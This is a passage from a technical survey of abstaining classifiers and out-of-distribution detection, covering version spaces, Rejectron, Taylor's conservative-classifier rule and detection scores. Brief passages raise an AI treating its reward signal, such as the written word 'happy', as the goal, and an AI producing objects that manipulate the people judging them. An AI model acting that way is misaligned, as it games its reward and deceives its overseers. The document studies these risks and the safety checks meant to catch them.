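Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, applied the principle to translating sentences into logical formulas. They prove that their system makes no errors, even if an adversary picks the distribution of training data, as long as the right mapping belongs to their family of models. The system checks whether infinitely many models agree by comparing only two. The road network shows how this can work. The known costs fix the first weight at 1 and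 require the other two to add up to 2, so (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0.7, 1.3) both fit. Both give 2 for the road [0, 1, 1], so its cost is settled. They give 0 and 1.3 for [0, 0, 1], so its cost is still unknown. If the second set of weights is chosen at random from those that fit, there is zero probability that it agrees with the first on a road whose cost is unsettled, because only one exact value would make them agree.

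### When the true rule is missing

All of these guarantees against error rely on realizability. Suppose the tank learner can represent brightness but not the type of tank. "The day is sunny" is then the only rule that fits the training photographs. Since the version space contains no other rule that could disagree, the learner confidently labels every American tank in sunshine as Soviet.

A KWIK learner may never detect that the true rule is missing from its hypothesis class. Li and colleagues note that an empty version space would reveal this. But the learner receives correct labels only when it abstains, and it never abstains again once a single hypothesis is left. Li and colleagues leave the case of a missing true rule as an open problem.

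Including more hypotheses makes it more likely that the true one is among them, but reduces the share of inputs the learner can answer. A learner that considers every possible rule is certain to include the true one. With just five yes/no features, there are 2^32 such rules, more than four billion. But the learner can't answer for any input it hasn't seen, because half of the rules that fit its examples answer "yes" and half answer "no". It can generalise only if it leaves some rules out, which risks leaving out the true one.

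Even moderately rich sets of hypotheses are difficult to learn. A conjunction is a rule that requires every listed feature to be present, such as "has wheels and has a turret". A learner that may make mistakes can learn conjunctions of n features with n + 1 mistakes, but Li and colleagues point out that a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions. With 40 features, that is about a million abstentions, compared with 41 mistakes. When Taylor and colleagues surveyed the field in 2016, efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple sets, such as small finite ones and linear rules with few dimensions.

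Agnostic methods drop the assumption of realizability. An agnostic version of KWIK by Szita and Szepesvári (2011) tolerates some true rules outside the learner's hypothesis class, but Taylor and colleagues warn that even with linear hypotheses it may need a number of labels exponential in the dimension. For learners trained on a single batch, Wiener and El-Yaniv's method in *Agnostic Selective Classification* guarantees that the learner's answers match those of the best hypothesis in its class. This is weaker than guaranteeing correct answers, because even the best hypothesis may be wrong, as when it detects sunny days instead of tanks. The exact method is too hard to compute, so they approximate it with support vector machines. In their tests, the approximation consistently beat the usual practice of abstaining near the decision boundary.

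### Sampling rival rules with neural networks

Nobody can list all the rules a neural network might learn, so engineers compare a few. The simplest way is to train an ensemble, several networks that start from different random weights, and to abstain when they disagree. But all of them may learn the same easy rule. Ten networks trained on the tank photographs could all learn to classify by brightness and give the same wrong answer for an American tank photographed in sunshine.

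Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, directly train several output layers, or heads, of one network to disagree. The heads share the rest of the network, and all of them must fit the labelled examples. Their predictions must also be as statistically independent as possible on unlabelled images from the conditions the system will face. If these images include tanks of both types in both kinds of weather, one head can sort by brightness and another by type of tank. A person then labels a few of the images on which the heads disagree most, and the system keeps the head that got them right. This is close to Arbital's suggestion of blocking one concept and learning another, except that the network learns both at the same time.

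Which rules can be told apart depends on the unlabelled images. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, explains why in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI alignment podcast AXRP. Suppose each training image shows either two zeros or two ones, one digit above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a network could fit the labels using only the upper left curve of one zero or any of hundreds of other fragments. If the unlabelled images include a zero above a one, rules based on the top digit and the bottom digit will give different answers. Images that mix the left half of one digit with the right half of another will distinguish rules based on other features.

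Armstrong uses the term concept extrapolation for extending a concept to situations in which the features that once defined it no longer go together. In one of his examples, an AI gets its reward from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". Once the AI becomes able to change the text, it should generate several candidates for what the reward was about, including the face and the writing. In the interview, Armstrong argues that for an AI trained on videos of happy people, the best-fitting hypothesis will always be that the videos themselves are the goal. He believes that if the AI has a good model of the world, actual human happiness would be easy to find among the next candidates, but says he has not proven this. His mathematical formalism doesn't settle the question, because it is general enough to produce toy examples where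 extrapolation works and others where it fails.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a later algorithm, ACE, which encourages its candidate rules to disagree confidently on only some of the unlabelled inputs. Requiring the rules to be fully independent can force them to disagree too often. Suppose half of the new photographs are sunny and half show Soviet tanks, but the two properties still match in 90% of them. The two sensible rules then disagree on 10% of the photographs, whereas two independent rules that each answered "yes" half the time would disagree on 50%. ACE matched or beat earlier methods on a set of benchmarks in which a misleading feature predicted the training labels perfectly. It was also competitive on a test of whether a system can tell real success from tampered measurements.

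These methods improve on an ordinary ensemble because they look for rules that fit the labelled data but disagree on the unlabelled data. They lack the guarantee of zero errors because a few heads are only a small sample of the rules that fit. They will miss a hazard if no head represents it or if it never appears in the unlabelled data.

### Bounding harm across plausible theories

Version spaces discard a hypothesis as soon as one label contradicts it, which is too strict for theories that only assign probabilities. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) therefore keep every theory that remains plausible and look for the one under which harm is most likely. Before an AI acts, a separate system uses these theories to estimate how likely the action is to cause harm, and blocks it if the estimate is too high.

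They prove that with i.i.d. data, the evidence eventually concentrates on the true theory. After enough observations, the true probability of harm is at most the probability predicted by a cautious theory. They choose this theory by multiplying each theory's plausibility by the harm it predicts and taking the highest product. Without the i.i.d. assumption, the evidence may never concentrate, so their second result uses a limit on how implausible the true theory can become.

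A wrong theory can overtake the true one through luck, but the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If the true theory starts at 1% and δ is 5%, then with 95% confidence its probability never drops below 0.05%. The safety system can therefore use the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory at or above that level as an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

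Up to 2,000 theories can be above 0.05% at once, and any one of them can block an action. A far-fetched theory in which making coffee is deadly would stop the coffee robot until evidence made that theory less plausible. The bound also requires the true theory to have some initial probability, which is realizability again, and someone has to define harm in terms that the theories can predict. Searching all plausible theories for the most alarming one may be infeasible for a realistic model of the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) builds on the idea by proposing a "Scientist AI", which would generate theories and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own, and could serve as such a check on other systems. This proposal is a research plan and doesn't remove these conditions.

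### Making what is most probably a burrito

Probabilities over hypotheses can also guide what a system makes. In *To me, the most natural way*, a comment on the burrito problem, Christiano (2016) proposed giving the AI a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean. The AI would then make the thing most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like thing. Suppose it considers three meanings with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. An ordinary burrito qualifies under all three, while a tiny one qualifies only under the first two and so has an 80% chance of being a burrito. The AI therefore makes the ordinary one.

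Yudkowsky doubted that this amounts to conservatism. If the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative ones are stale, the object most certain to be a burrito might have no staleness at all, or might be even more extreme in its freshness. The AI might also learn to model the people who judge burritos, and then produce a strange object that makes them suddenly certain it is a burrito when they see it. He allowed that a wide enough mixture of hypotheses might solve this, for example by including the hypothesis that something too fresh isn't a burrito. He also thought that trying to learn narrow concepts directly might be easier to engineer.

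The AI's choice can depend on whether it considers that one hypothesis. Suppose that, under every meaning the AI considers, an ordinary burrito has a 98% chance of qualifying and an unnaturally fresh one has a 99.9% chance. The AI makes the unnatural one. Now suppose the AI assigns 5% probability to a meaning that excludes anything too fresh, but under which the ordinary burrito still has a 98% chance. The unnatural burrito's overall chance falls to 94.9%, so the AI makes the ordinary one. Christiano acknowledged that his approach needs a good distribution over meanings, and added that Yudkowsky's does too.

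When no option is good, maximising probability also differs from requiring agreement. If the best available object has only a 60% chance of being a burrito, an AI following Christiano's rule as he stated it makes that object anyway, while a learner that needed every plausible meaning to agree would stop and ask.

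## Rejecting inputs that the training data make improbable

A learner can also decide when to abstain by checking how probable an input was in training, which doesn't require comparing hypotheses. In her post on conservative classifiers, Taylor derived how often a system should still answer when an input is much more probable in use than in training. Her motivating example is a system that learns moral judgments from people's answers to ordinary problems and then has to judge whether to tile the universe with tiny smiley faces.

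### Taylor's rule

Using the classifier's answer on an input x incurs an unknown, nonnegative loss c(x). The only other information about c is that its average over the training inputs is at most 1. Abstaining always incurs a loss of k. For each x, the system chooses π(x), the probability of using the classifier, to minimise its expected loss under the worst nonnegative c that satisfies the bound on the training average.

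To find that worst case, imagine an opponent who decides which answers are costly. The opponent has a budget of 1, measured under the training distribution. Making the answer on x cost c uses up p_train(x)·c of the budget and adds p_test(x)·π(x)·c to the system's expected cost in use. Each unit of budget therefore adds p_test(x)·π(x)/p_train(x), so the opponent spends everything on the input with the highest ratio. If the system wants to keep this ratio at or below some number d and still answer as often as possible, it should set

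π(x) = min(1, d·p_train(x)/p_test(x)).

The worst-case expected cost is then

d + k Σ max(0, p_test(x) − d·p_train(x)),

where the second term is the cost of abstaining. The system picks the d that makes the total smallest.

Suppose ordinary inputs have probability 0.99 in training and 0.9 in use, strange inputs have probability 0.01 in training and 0.1 in use, and k = 5. Raising d adds 1 per unit to the first term and lowers the abstention term by 5 times the training probability of the inputs on which the system still sometimes abstains. At first these are all the inputs, so the abstention term falls by 5 per unit. Once d reaches 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91, the system answers every ordinary input, and raising d further would lower the abstention term by only 0.05 per unit. This is less than the 1 added to the first term, so the best d is about 0.91, and the system answers 0.91 × 0.01/0.1,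 or about 9%, of strange inputs.

| Policy | Strange inputs answered | Worst-case expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100% | 10.00 |
| Always abstain | 0% | 5.00 |
| Answer only ordinary inputs | 0% | 1.41 |
| Taylor's rule | 9% | 1.36 |

A classifier that always answers does so badly because strange inputs are rare in training. It could have a loss of 100 on every strange input and still average 1 in training. In use, strange inputs are ten times as common, so its average loss rises to 10.

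### Where the rule breaks down

Taylor found it somewhat worrying that the system uses the classifier on every input with some probability. Suppose that, in the example, the strange inputs really do carry a loss of 100 each and the ordinary ones carry none. Taylor's rule then has an expected loss of 1.36, compared with 0.50 for a system that refuses every strange input. If the ordinary inputs carry all the loss instead, the figures are 1.36 and 1.41. Randomizing therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.05 when the strange inputs are harmless, but increases it by 0.86 when they are harmful, which is the case that safety researchers worry about.

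If each input includes a timestamp, every input after deployment is later than any training example, so its probability under the training distribution is zero and the system always abstains. An engineer can delete the timestamp, but only after judging that time doesn't matter to the answer.

Less obvious details can have the same effect. Suppose ten irrelevant features each appear independently in half of the training inputs, but a new camera makes all ten appear in every input after deployment. Each new input is then 2^10 = 1,024 times as probable in deployment as in training. With k = 5, the best policy is to abstain every time, because the classifier's average performance in training is consistent with terrible performance on 1 input in 1,024.

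The rule also needs an accurate prediction of the inputs the system will meet, and it needs the training distribution, which engineers have to estimate for inputs as complicated as images. If engineers know only that one of several predictors is accurate, Taylor suggested keeping them all and guarding against the worst case among them. Her analysis assumes that the total harm is the sum of the harm from each input, which leaves out errors that do harm only in combination. It also assumes that the system's decisions don't affect later inputs, although they usually do when the system acts in the world. For a sequence of inputs, p_test(x) in the rule becomes the expected number of times x will appear.

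Taylor thought some of the caution was avoidable. A classifier may be guaranteed to perform well on several distributions, and each guarantee would justify answering more inputs. If the system predicts that it will receive a kind of input its training barely covered, it could send a few examples to a person to label in advance.

### Looking for rivals among unlabelled inputs

Taylor's opponent can make the classifier wrong on any set of inputs, even a contrived one such as exactly those photographs with all ten camera features. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) rule out most of these possibilities by assuming that the true rule belongs to a known family with a finite VC dimension. Their learner doesn't need to know the training distribution or the deployment distribution. It receives n labelled training examples and n unlabelled inputs from deployment, and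 it returns a classifier and the set of inputs on which to trust it.

The learner must rarely answer wrongly in deployment and rarely abstain on inputs from the training distribution. Its abstention rate in deployment can't be guaranteed to be low, because the inputs there may have nothing in common with the training data. However, that rate can exceed the rate on training inputs by at most the total variation distance between the two input distributions, which is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one into the other. This distance is 0.09 in Taylor's example, so a learner that abstains on 1% of training inputs abstains on at most 10% of inputs in deployment.

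The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier. It then searches the family of classifiers for a second one that agrees with the first on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the unlabelled inputs as possible. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the unlabelled inputs, the system abstains wherever they disagree, and the algorithm repeats the search on the remaining inputs. It stops when no such classifier disagrees with the first on more than a share ε.

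An engineer can find each rival by ordinary training on an artificial dataset. The dataset contains n + 1 copies of each training example with the classifier's label, and one copy of each remaining unlabelled input with the opposite label. Any rule that makes as few errors as possible on this dataset can serve as the rival.

The true rule is a possible rival because it agrees with the classifier on all the training examples. If the classifier were wrong on more than ε of the remaining inputs, the true rule would disagree with it on those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Abstentions are limited because each round removes more than ε of the unlabelled inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, and no round removes a training example. As with the strips inside the vaccine box, a region that n random examples all missed probably holds little of the training distribution, provided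 that a few simple rules define it.

Rejectron can answer when a learner that requires unanimity must abstain. Suppose a scan is abnormal if one measurement falls within some unknown interval, and every training scan is normal. Any new value might lie in a tiny abnormal interval, so the unanimous learner abstains on every value it hasn't seen. Rejectron abstains only in gaps between training values that contain many new scans, and answers "normal" elsewhere. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which include no COVID-19 cases. New scans of COVID-19 patients might each look normal but be suspicious as a group.

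With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron abstains on at most a share ε* of training inputs and wrongly answers at most 2ε* of inputs in use, where

ε* = √(8v ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

and v is the VC dimension. The table gives these limits for 95% confidence.

| Family of rules | n | Abstentions on training inputs | Wrong answers in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals on a line (v = 2) | 100,000 | 4.5% | 8.9% |
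| Intervals on a line (v = 2) | 1,000,000 | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| Flat boundaries, 100 features (v = 101) | 100,000 | 31% | 63% |
| Flat boundaries, 100 features (v = 101) | 1,000,000 | 11% | 22% |

Actual rates may be far lower than these limits. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on √(v/n) in general, except by constant and logarithmic factors. Halving both rates therefore takes about four times as much data, whereas without a shift, halving the error takes only about twice as much. The error rate is also a fraction of all inputs in use, including those the system didn't answer. If the system abstains on 90% of them, an error rate of 5% means half of its answers are wrong.

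The guarantee on errors holds even if an adversary who has seen the classifier picks the inputs. A spammer who finds one image that a filter misclassifies can send thousands of near-copies, and no method that decides in advance which inputs to abstain on can respond to them. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this with classifiers trained on eight handwritten lowercase letters. One test set mixed ordinary letters with copies of misclassified ones, each copy with a single pixel slightly changed. A second mixed lowercase with capital letters.

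The paper's simplest method trained another classifier to distinguish training images from test images, and abstained on any that clearly looked like test images. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors on either test set and seldom abstained on ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a network that uses only training data to learn when to abstain, had an error rate of 0.8% on the set with capitals but 77% on the set with near-copies.

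Rejectron's guarantee depends on realizability. If the best rule in the family is wrong on 1% of inputs both in training and in use, no learner can guarantee that both rates will be below √(0.01/8), or about 3.5%.

### Paying for abstentions again

*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) returns to a fixed penalty for abstaining, as in Chow's rule and Taylor's. The learner chooses its abstentions to minimise the largest loss it could incur on the unlabelled inputs if any one of the rules in the version space were true. The calculation uses only the labelled examples and the unlabelled inputs, so the learner doesn't have to estimate any probabilities.

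If a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs k, the learner's expected cost in Taylor's notation is at most

d·r + k Σ max(0, p_test(x) − d·p_train(x)), where r = 2v log₂(3n)/n,

for whichever d of at least 1 makes this smallest. Taylor's formula has the same form, with the classifier's average training cost of 1 in place of r. A learner that knows neither distribution can therefore get much the same kind of guarantee as Taylor's system, which knows both, provided that the true rule belongs to the family.

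The formula also shows how more data can justify answering strange inputs. With the probabilities from Taylor's example, a family of intervals, an abstention penalty of 0.2, and 10,000 examples, r is about 0.006. The best choice is then d = 1, which allows for abstaining on the excess of strange inputs and gives a limit of about 0.024. With a million examples, r falls to about 0.00009 and the best choice is d = 10, which allows for no abstentions and gives a limit of about 0.0009. The training data now include 10,000 strange inputs, though these are still only 1% of the total.

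### How hard the computation is

Rejectron must repeatedly find the rule that makes the fewest errors on a dataset, even when no rule fits the data perfectly. This is computationally intractable for many simple families of rules. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaces this step with reliable learning, an easier task in which the learner must almost entirely avoid one kind of error, such as false positives.

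The Slice-and-Dice algorithm splits the inputs by the label the classifier gives them. Within each part, it trains further classifiers to pick out inputs that almost certainly come from deployment rather than training, and the system abstains on those. The split is necessary. Suppose every rule in the family is a straight line through the origin, the training points are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the deployment inputs also include (0, 1) and (0, −1). The training labels don't determine the labels of the two new points, so the system should abstain on both. But a line through the origin always puts opposite points on opposite sides, so no rule in the family can separate the two training points from the two new ones. After the split, each part contains one training point and one new point, which a line can separate.

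Kalai and Kanade prove that reliable learning is also necessary, in the sense that any efficient method of this kind could be turned into an efficient reliable learner. Some families of rules can be learned efficiently this way. For example, a parity rule answers "yes" when an odd number of chosen bits are 1, and a learner can abstain on any input whose label doesn't follow from the training labels by addition, as with the road costs. Conjunctions are probably too hard, because an efficient method for them would also learn DNF formulas, which join many conjunctions with "or". Nobody has found an efficient way to do that since Leslie Valiant posed the problem in 1984.

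### Accepting or refusing a whole batch

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) have the learner accept or reject a whole batch of unlabelled inputs. If it accepts, it returns a classifier that is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs from the same source as the batch. To prevent the learner from always rejecting, they require it to accept with high probability when the inputs follow the training distribution exactly.

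The number of samples needed to test whether two distributions are close can grow exponentially with the number of features. One method instead compares moments, which are averages of features and of products of a few features. Suppose the true rule lies between two polynomials that nearly coincide, on average, over the training inputs. The squared gap between them is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments of the new inputs match those of the training inputs, the average gap is still small, and a polynomial that fits the training labels should also fit the unseen labels.

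This approach requires no assumption about the inputs in use, but it needs a well-behaved training distribution. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan apply it to flat boundaries, decision trees and several other families when the training inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution or are uniformly random bit strings, though few real datasets resemble either. Convex regions remain hard even under these distributions, because the running time must grow exponentially with the number of features, while ordinary learning takes time exponential in roughly the square root of that number.

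If a learner is required to accept a batch only if its distribution is identical to the training distribution, it can still reject batches over trivial differences. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, 2024) describes learners that accept despite a moderate shift and gives efficient algorithms for abstaining on individual inputs. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends batch testing from labels to numerical predictions, including those of small networks with one hidden layer.

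Refusing whole batches is no easier than abstaining on single inputs if the training distribution can be anything. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* by converting a learner that refuses batches into one that abstains on single inputs. A learner that refuses a batch must have detected some difference from the training data, since it would have accepted a batch that matched. The conversion turns this difference into a weak test for single inputs and applies the test repeatedly to divide the input space into regions. The resulting system uses the batch learner's classifier in regions where that learner accepts, and abstains in regions where almost all the inputs come from deployment rather than training.

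The difficulty with conjunctions carries over to flat boundaries, so even these are probably intractable for batch learners without an assumption about the training distribution. Klivans, Patel and colleagues found an efficient method for flat boundaries that works whatever the two distributions are, provided that the learner can, before seeing the batch, ask for the labels of inputs it chooses. Taylor had also suggested asking people for extra labels in advance, but her system would choose what to ask by predicting which inputs it would meet.

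*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) keeps the assumption and gives much faster algorithms for abstaining on single inputs. The method looks for a polynomial whose average, over the inputs that the classifier labels "yes", is much larger in use than in training. It abstains on the inputs where the polynomial is largest, and repeats this for both labels until no such polynomial is left. For DNF formulas on uniformly random bits, the running time is close to that of ordinary learning.

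Their guarantee also covers cases where no rule is exactly right, but it weakens quickly. Suppose the best rule is wrong on 1% of inputs both in training and in use, and the system may abstain on 10% of training inputs. The limit on wrong answers in use is about 1% + (1% + 1%)/0.1, or 21%. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for batch learners in such cases, and shows that meeting it is at least as hard as learning from arbitrarily noisy labels without distribution shift.

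### When detection can't be learned

All of these learners see unlabelled inputs from deployment or, in Taylor's case, predict them, but a detector of unfamiliar inputs often has only the training data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues study when such a detector can succeed. It must label familiar inputs correctly and put everything else into one extra class, "unfamiliar". They call detection learnable if, as the training data grow, the detector's expected error approaches the lowest that its family of classifiers allows, whichever unfamiliar inputs it receives.

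A detector trained only on familiar inputs can't be guaranteed to tell them apart from unfamiliar ones if the two distributions can be anything. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over either the lower or the upper half of that range. A detector's score is the average of its error rates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so lower is better. If the unfamiliar inputs are in the lower half, a detector that rejects the lower half scores 25%, because it wrongly rejects half of the familiar inputs and catches all the unfamiliar ones. If they are in the upper half, the same detector scores 75%. Every detector averages 50% across the two cases, and more training data can't help because the training data are the same in both.

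Fang and colleagues show that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. When they don't overlap, fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A detector could then, in principle, memorise every familiar input and reject the rest. The number of possible digital images is finite, but far too large for memorisation to be useful.

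More practical conditions restrict which distributions can occur. If only finitely many familiar distributions are possible, Fang and colleagues show that a compatibility condition is necessary and sufficient for detection to be learnable. Roughly, some classifier in the family must be close to the best on familiar inputs and on every kind of unfamiliar input that might accompany them. The overlapping halves violate this condition. It is easier to meet with images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in subject and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that no one should expect a single detection algorithm to work everywhere.

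*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that some of the negative results come from requiring one sample size to suffice for every distribution. Several of these results become positive if the number of examples needed may depend on the distribution, but then a developer who doesn't know the distribution can't tell in advance how many examples are enough.

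These impossibility results don't contradict Rejectron's guarantee, because Rejectron is given unlabelled inputs from deployment and has an easier task. It may answer an unfamiliar input if no rival classifier would label it differently, and its guarantee assumes that the true rule gives every input one of the known labels. In Fang and colleagues' setting, a letter shown to a digit classifier has no correct digit label, so any digit is an error.

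### What a deployed system may lack

Rejectron and the methods that followed it need a sample of unlabelled inputs from deployment before they can decide where to abstain. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a system which must answer immediately could apply the method afterwards. A filter for offensive images, for example, could recheck each day's images and send the doubtful ones to a person. Rechecking helps only if someone can still undo the effects of a wrong answer.

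Most of the guarantees also assume that an input's correct label stays the same. Goldwasser and colleagues note that US law defines certain illegal images by their content alone, so the assumption holds for those images until the law changes. It may fail for a coffee robot if its owner starts to mind things that didn't matter before.

The guarantees limit the share of wrong answers, but Taylor and colleagues' standard allows no mistakes. For a fixed batch of 100,000 candidate designs, Goldwasser and colleagues' limit is about 2.7%, even for a family as simple as intervals on a line. Up to 2,700 bad designs could therefore pass, and a system that searches among the designs may well choose one.

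## Detecting unfamiliar inputs in deep networks

Engineers who deploy a deep network usually have neither a sample of the inputs it will receive nor a simple family of rules known to contain the true rule. They commonly take a trained network, compute a score for how familiar each input looks, and make the system abstain when the score falls below a threshold. Setting the threshold requires only familiar data. To keep 95% of familiar inputs, they pick the value that 95% of the scores in a held-out sample of familiar inputs exceed.

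### What the scores compute

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, meaning its highest softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, but warned that the number is misleading on its own. Their digit classifier averaged 91% confidence on random noise. The score can still help if familiar inputs usually score even higher, because the threshold can be set high, for example at 97%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with showing how to test detectors by using existing datasets as the unfamiliar inputs.

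Because softmax uses only the gaps between label scores, 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 12, 11 and 10. But the overall level is a useful clue if familiar inputs tend to get higher scores all round. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep this clue by computing an energy,

E(x) = −log Σ e^(fᵢ(x)),

where fᵢ(x) is the score for label i. Low energy counts as familiar. The two sets of scores above have energies of −2.4 and −12.4. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave a familiar photograph a confidence of 1.00 and a house number 0.99, while the energies were −11.2 and −7.1. A close relative of energy is the maximum logit, which is just the highest label score before softmax.

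Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with how probable an input is under the training distribution, but the usual training loss doesn't guarantee this. Adding 10 to every label score for one input lowers its energy by 10 but leaves its softmax probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Energy can detect unfamiliar inputs only to the extent that trained networks happen to give familiar inputs higher scores.

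Distance scores use the network's features, the numbers in the layer just before the label scores. The Mahalanobis score finds the average features μ_c for each label c and measures how far the new input's features z are from the nearest average:

min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The matrix Σ records how the features vary around their averages, so the formula measures distance along each direction in units of the spread in that direction. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a displacement of 5 adds 0.25 to the score along the first and 25 along the second. Another score uses the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest training example and doesn't assume that each label's features follow a bell-shaped distribution.

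The fourth approach detects unfamiliar inputs with a generative model instead of the classifier. An engineer trains the model to estimate the distribution of the inputs, then rejects any input to which the model assigns a low probability density.

### Two measures and a missing number

Researchers usually report two measures of a detector. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random familiar input scores as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The false-acceptance rate, called FPR95 in technical papers, is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

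A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless at a particular threshold. Suppose a detector accepts inputs that score above a threshold, which is set to keep 95% of familiar inputs. If 90% of unfamiliar inputs score below every familiar input and the other 10% score above them all, the AUROC is 90% and the false-acceptance rate is 10%. If every unfamiliar input instead scores just above the lowest tenth of familiar inputs, the AUROC is still 90%, but the detector accepts every unfamiliar input.

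Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the share of flagged inputs that are unfamiliar does, and this matters to anyone who has to check them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and 30% of unfamiliar ones. It flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar inputs and 70 of the unfamiliar ones. So only 70 of the 565 flagged inputs are unfamiliar, and the detector misses the other 30 unfamiliar inputs.

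| Unfamiliar inputs in 10,000 | Inputs flagged | Share of flagged inputs that are unfamiliar | Unfamiliar inputs let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 507 | 1.4% | 3 |
| 100 | 565 | 12% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1,150 | 61% | 300 |
| 5,000 | 3,750 | 93% | 1,500 |

Researchers often test detectors on familiar and unfamiliar sets of similar size, as in the bottom row. Hendrycks and Gimpel noted that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much larger than the other, and also reported a measure based on precision, the share of flags that are correct. For a system that searches among candidate designs, the last column may matter more than the flags.

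### Early results

In early tests, the confidence score did well on inputs that looked very different from the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 95% for a CIFAR-10 classifier shown photographs of scenes. The score did worse on inputs closer to the training data. They trained a system on the *Wall Street Journal* to label parts of speech, then tested it on other kinds of text. The AUROC was 80% on tweets and 61% on weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. The system's average confidence on the weblogs was 93%.

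Later papers reported large gains. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) proposed slightly altering each image to raise the network's confidence and rescaling the scores before applying softmax. It reported that this cut the false-acceptance rate from 34.7% to 4.3%. Liu and colleagues found that scoring images by energy lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average false-acceptance rate from 51% to 33% across six unfamiliar datasets. The average AUROC rose by only one percentage point, and it fell on house numbers and pictures of textures. When they also trained the network to give high energies to a large collection of extra pictures, the false-acceptance rate fell to 3.3%.

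### When a generative model prefers the wrong images

Generative models seemed like the principled choice for detecting improbable inputs because they estimate how likely an input is. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether these models give higher likelihood to familiar images. They trained Glow, a model that computes an exact density, on one dataset, then measured the likelihood of test images from that dataset and from another. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

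| Glow trained on | Test images from the same dataset | Test images from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |

Both models assigned higher densities to images of a kind absent from their training data than to images of the kind they were trained on. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.07 bits per value comes to about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that rejected low-density images would accept the house numbers and reject the CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with two other types of generative model, and with Glow models trained on celebrity faces and on ImageNet. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher densities to CIFAR-10 images.

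They traced the effect, in a restricted class of these models, partly to how much the images in each dataset vary. As an idealised example, suppose the familiar inputs are lists of 3,072 independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The list of all zeros has the highest density, e^1536 times that of a typical input. But practically no sample comes near it, because some of the numbers are always well away from zero. Inputs that vary less than the training data can lie close to that peak and get a higher density than the training data.

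Scoring inputs by their density can be a poor way to detect unfamiliar ones, even when the density model is perfect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 and unfamiliar ones follow an identical curve centred at 2. Scoring inputs by their true density under the first curve gives an AUROC of about 86%. Treating lower values as more familiar gives 92%, although this rule corresponds to an absurd density model centred infinitely far to the left. The true density does worse because it gives a low score to inputs such as −3, which are improbable under the familiar curve but far more likely to have come from it than from the unfamiliar one.

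The better rule depends on knowing that the unfamiliar inputs lie to the right. A detector needs the ratio of the two densities, and a model of the training data gives only one of them. Taylor's rule uses this ratio, so she had to assume a prediction of the inputs in use.

### Better classifiers and better detectors

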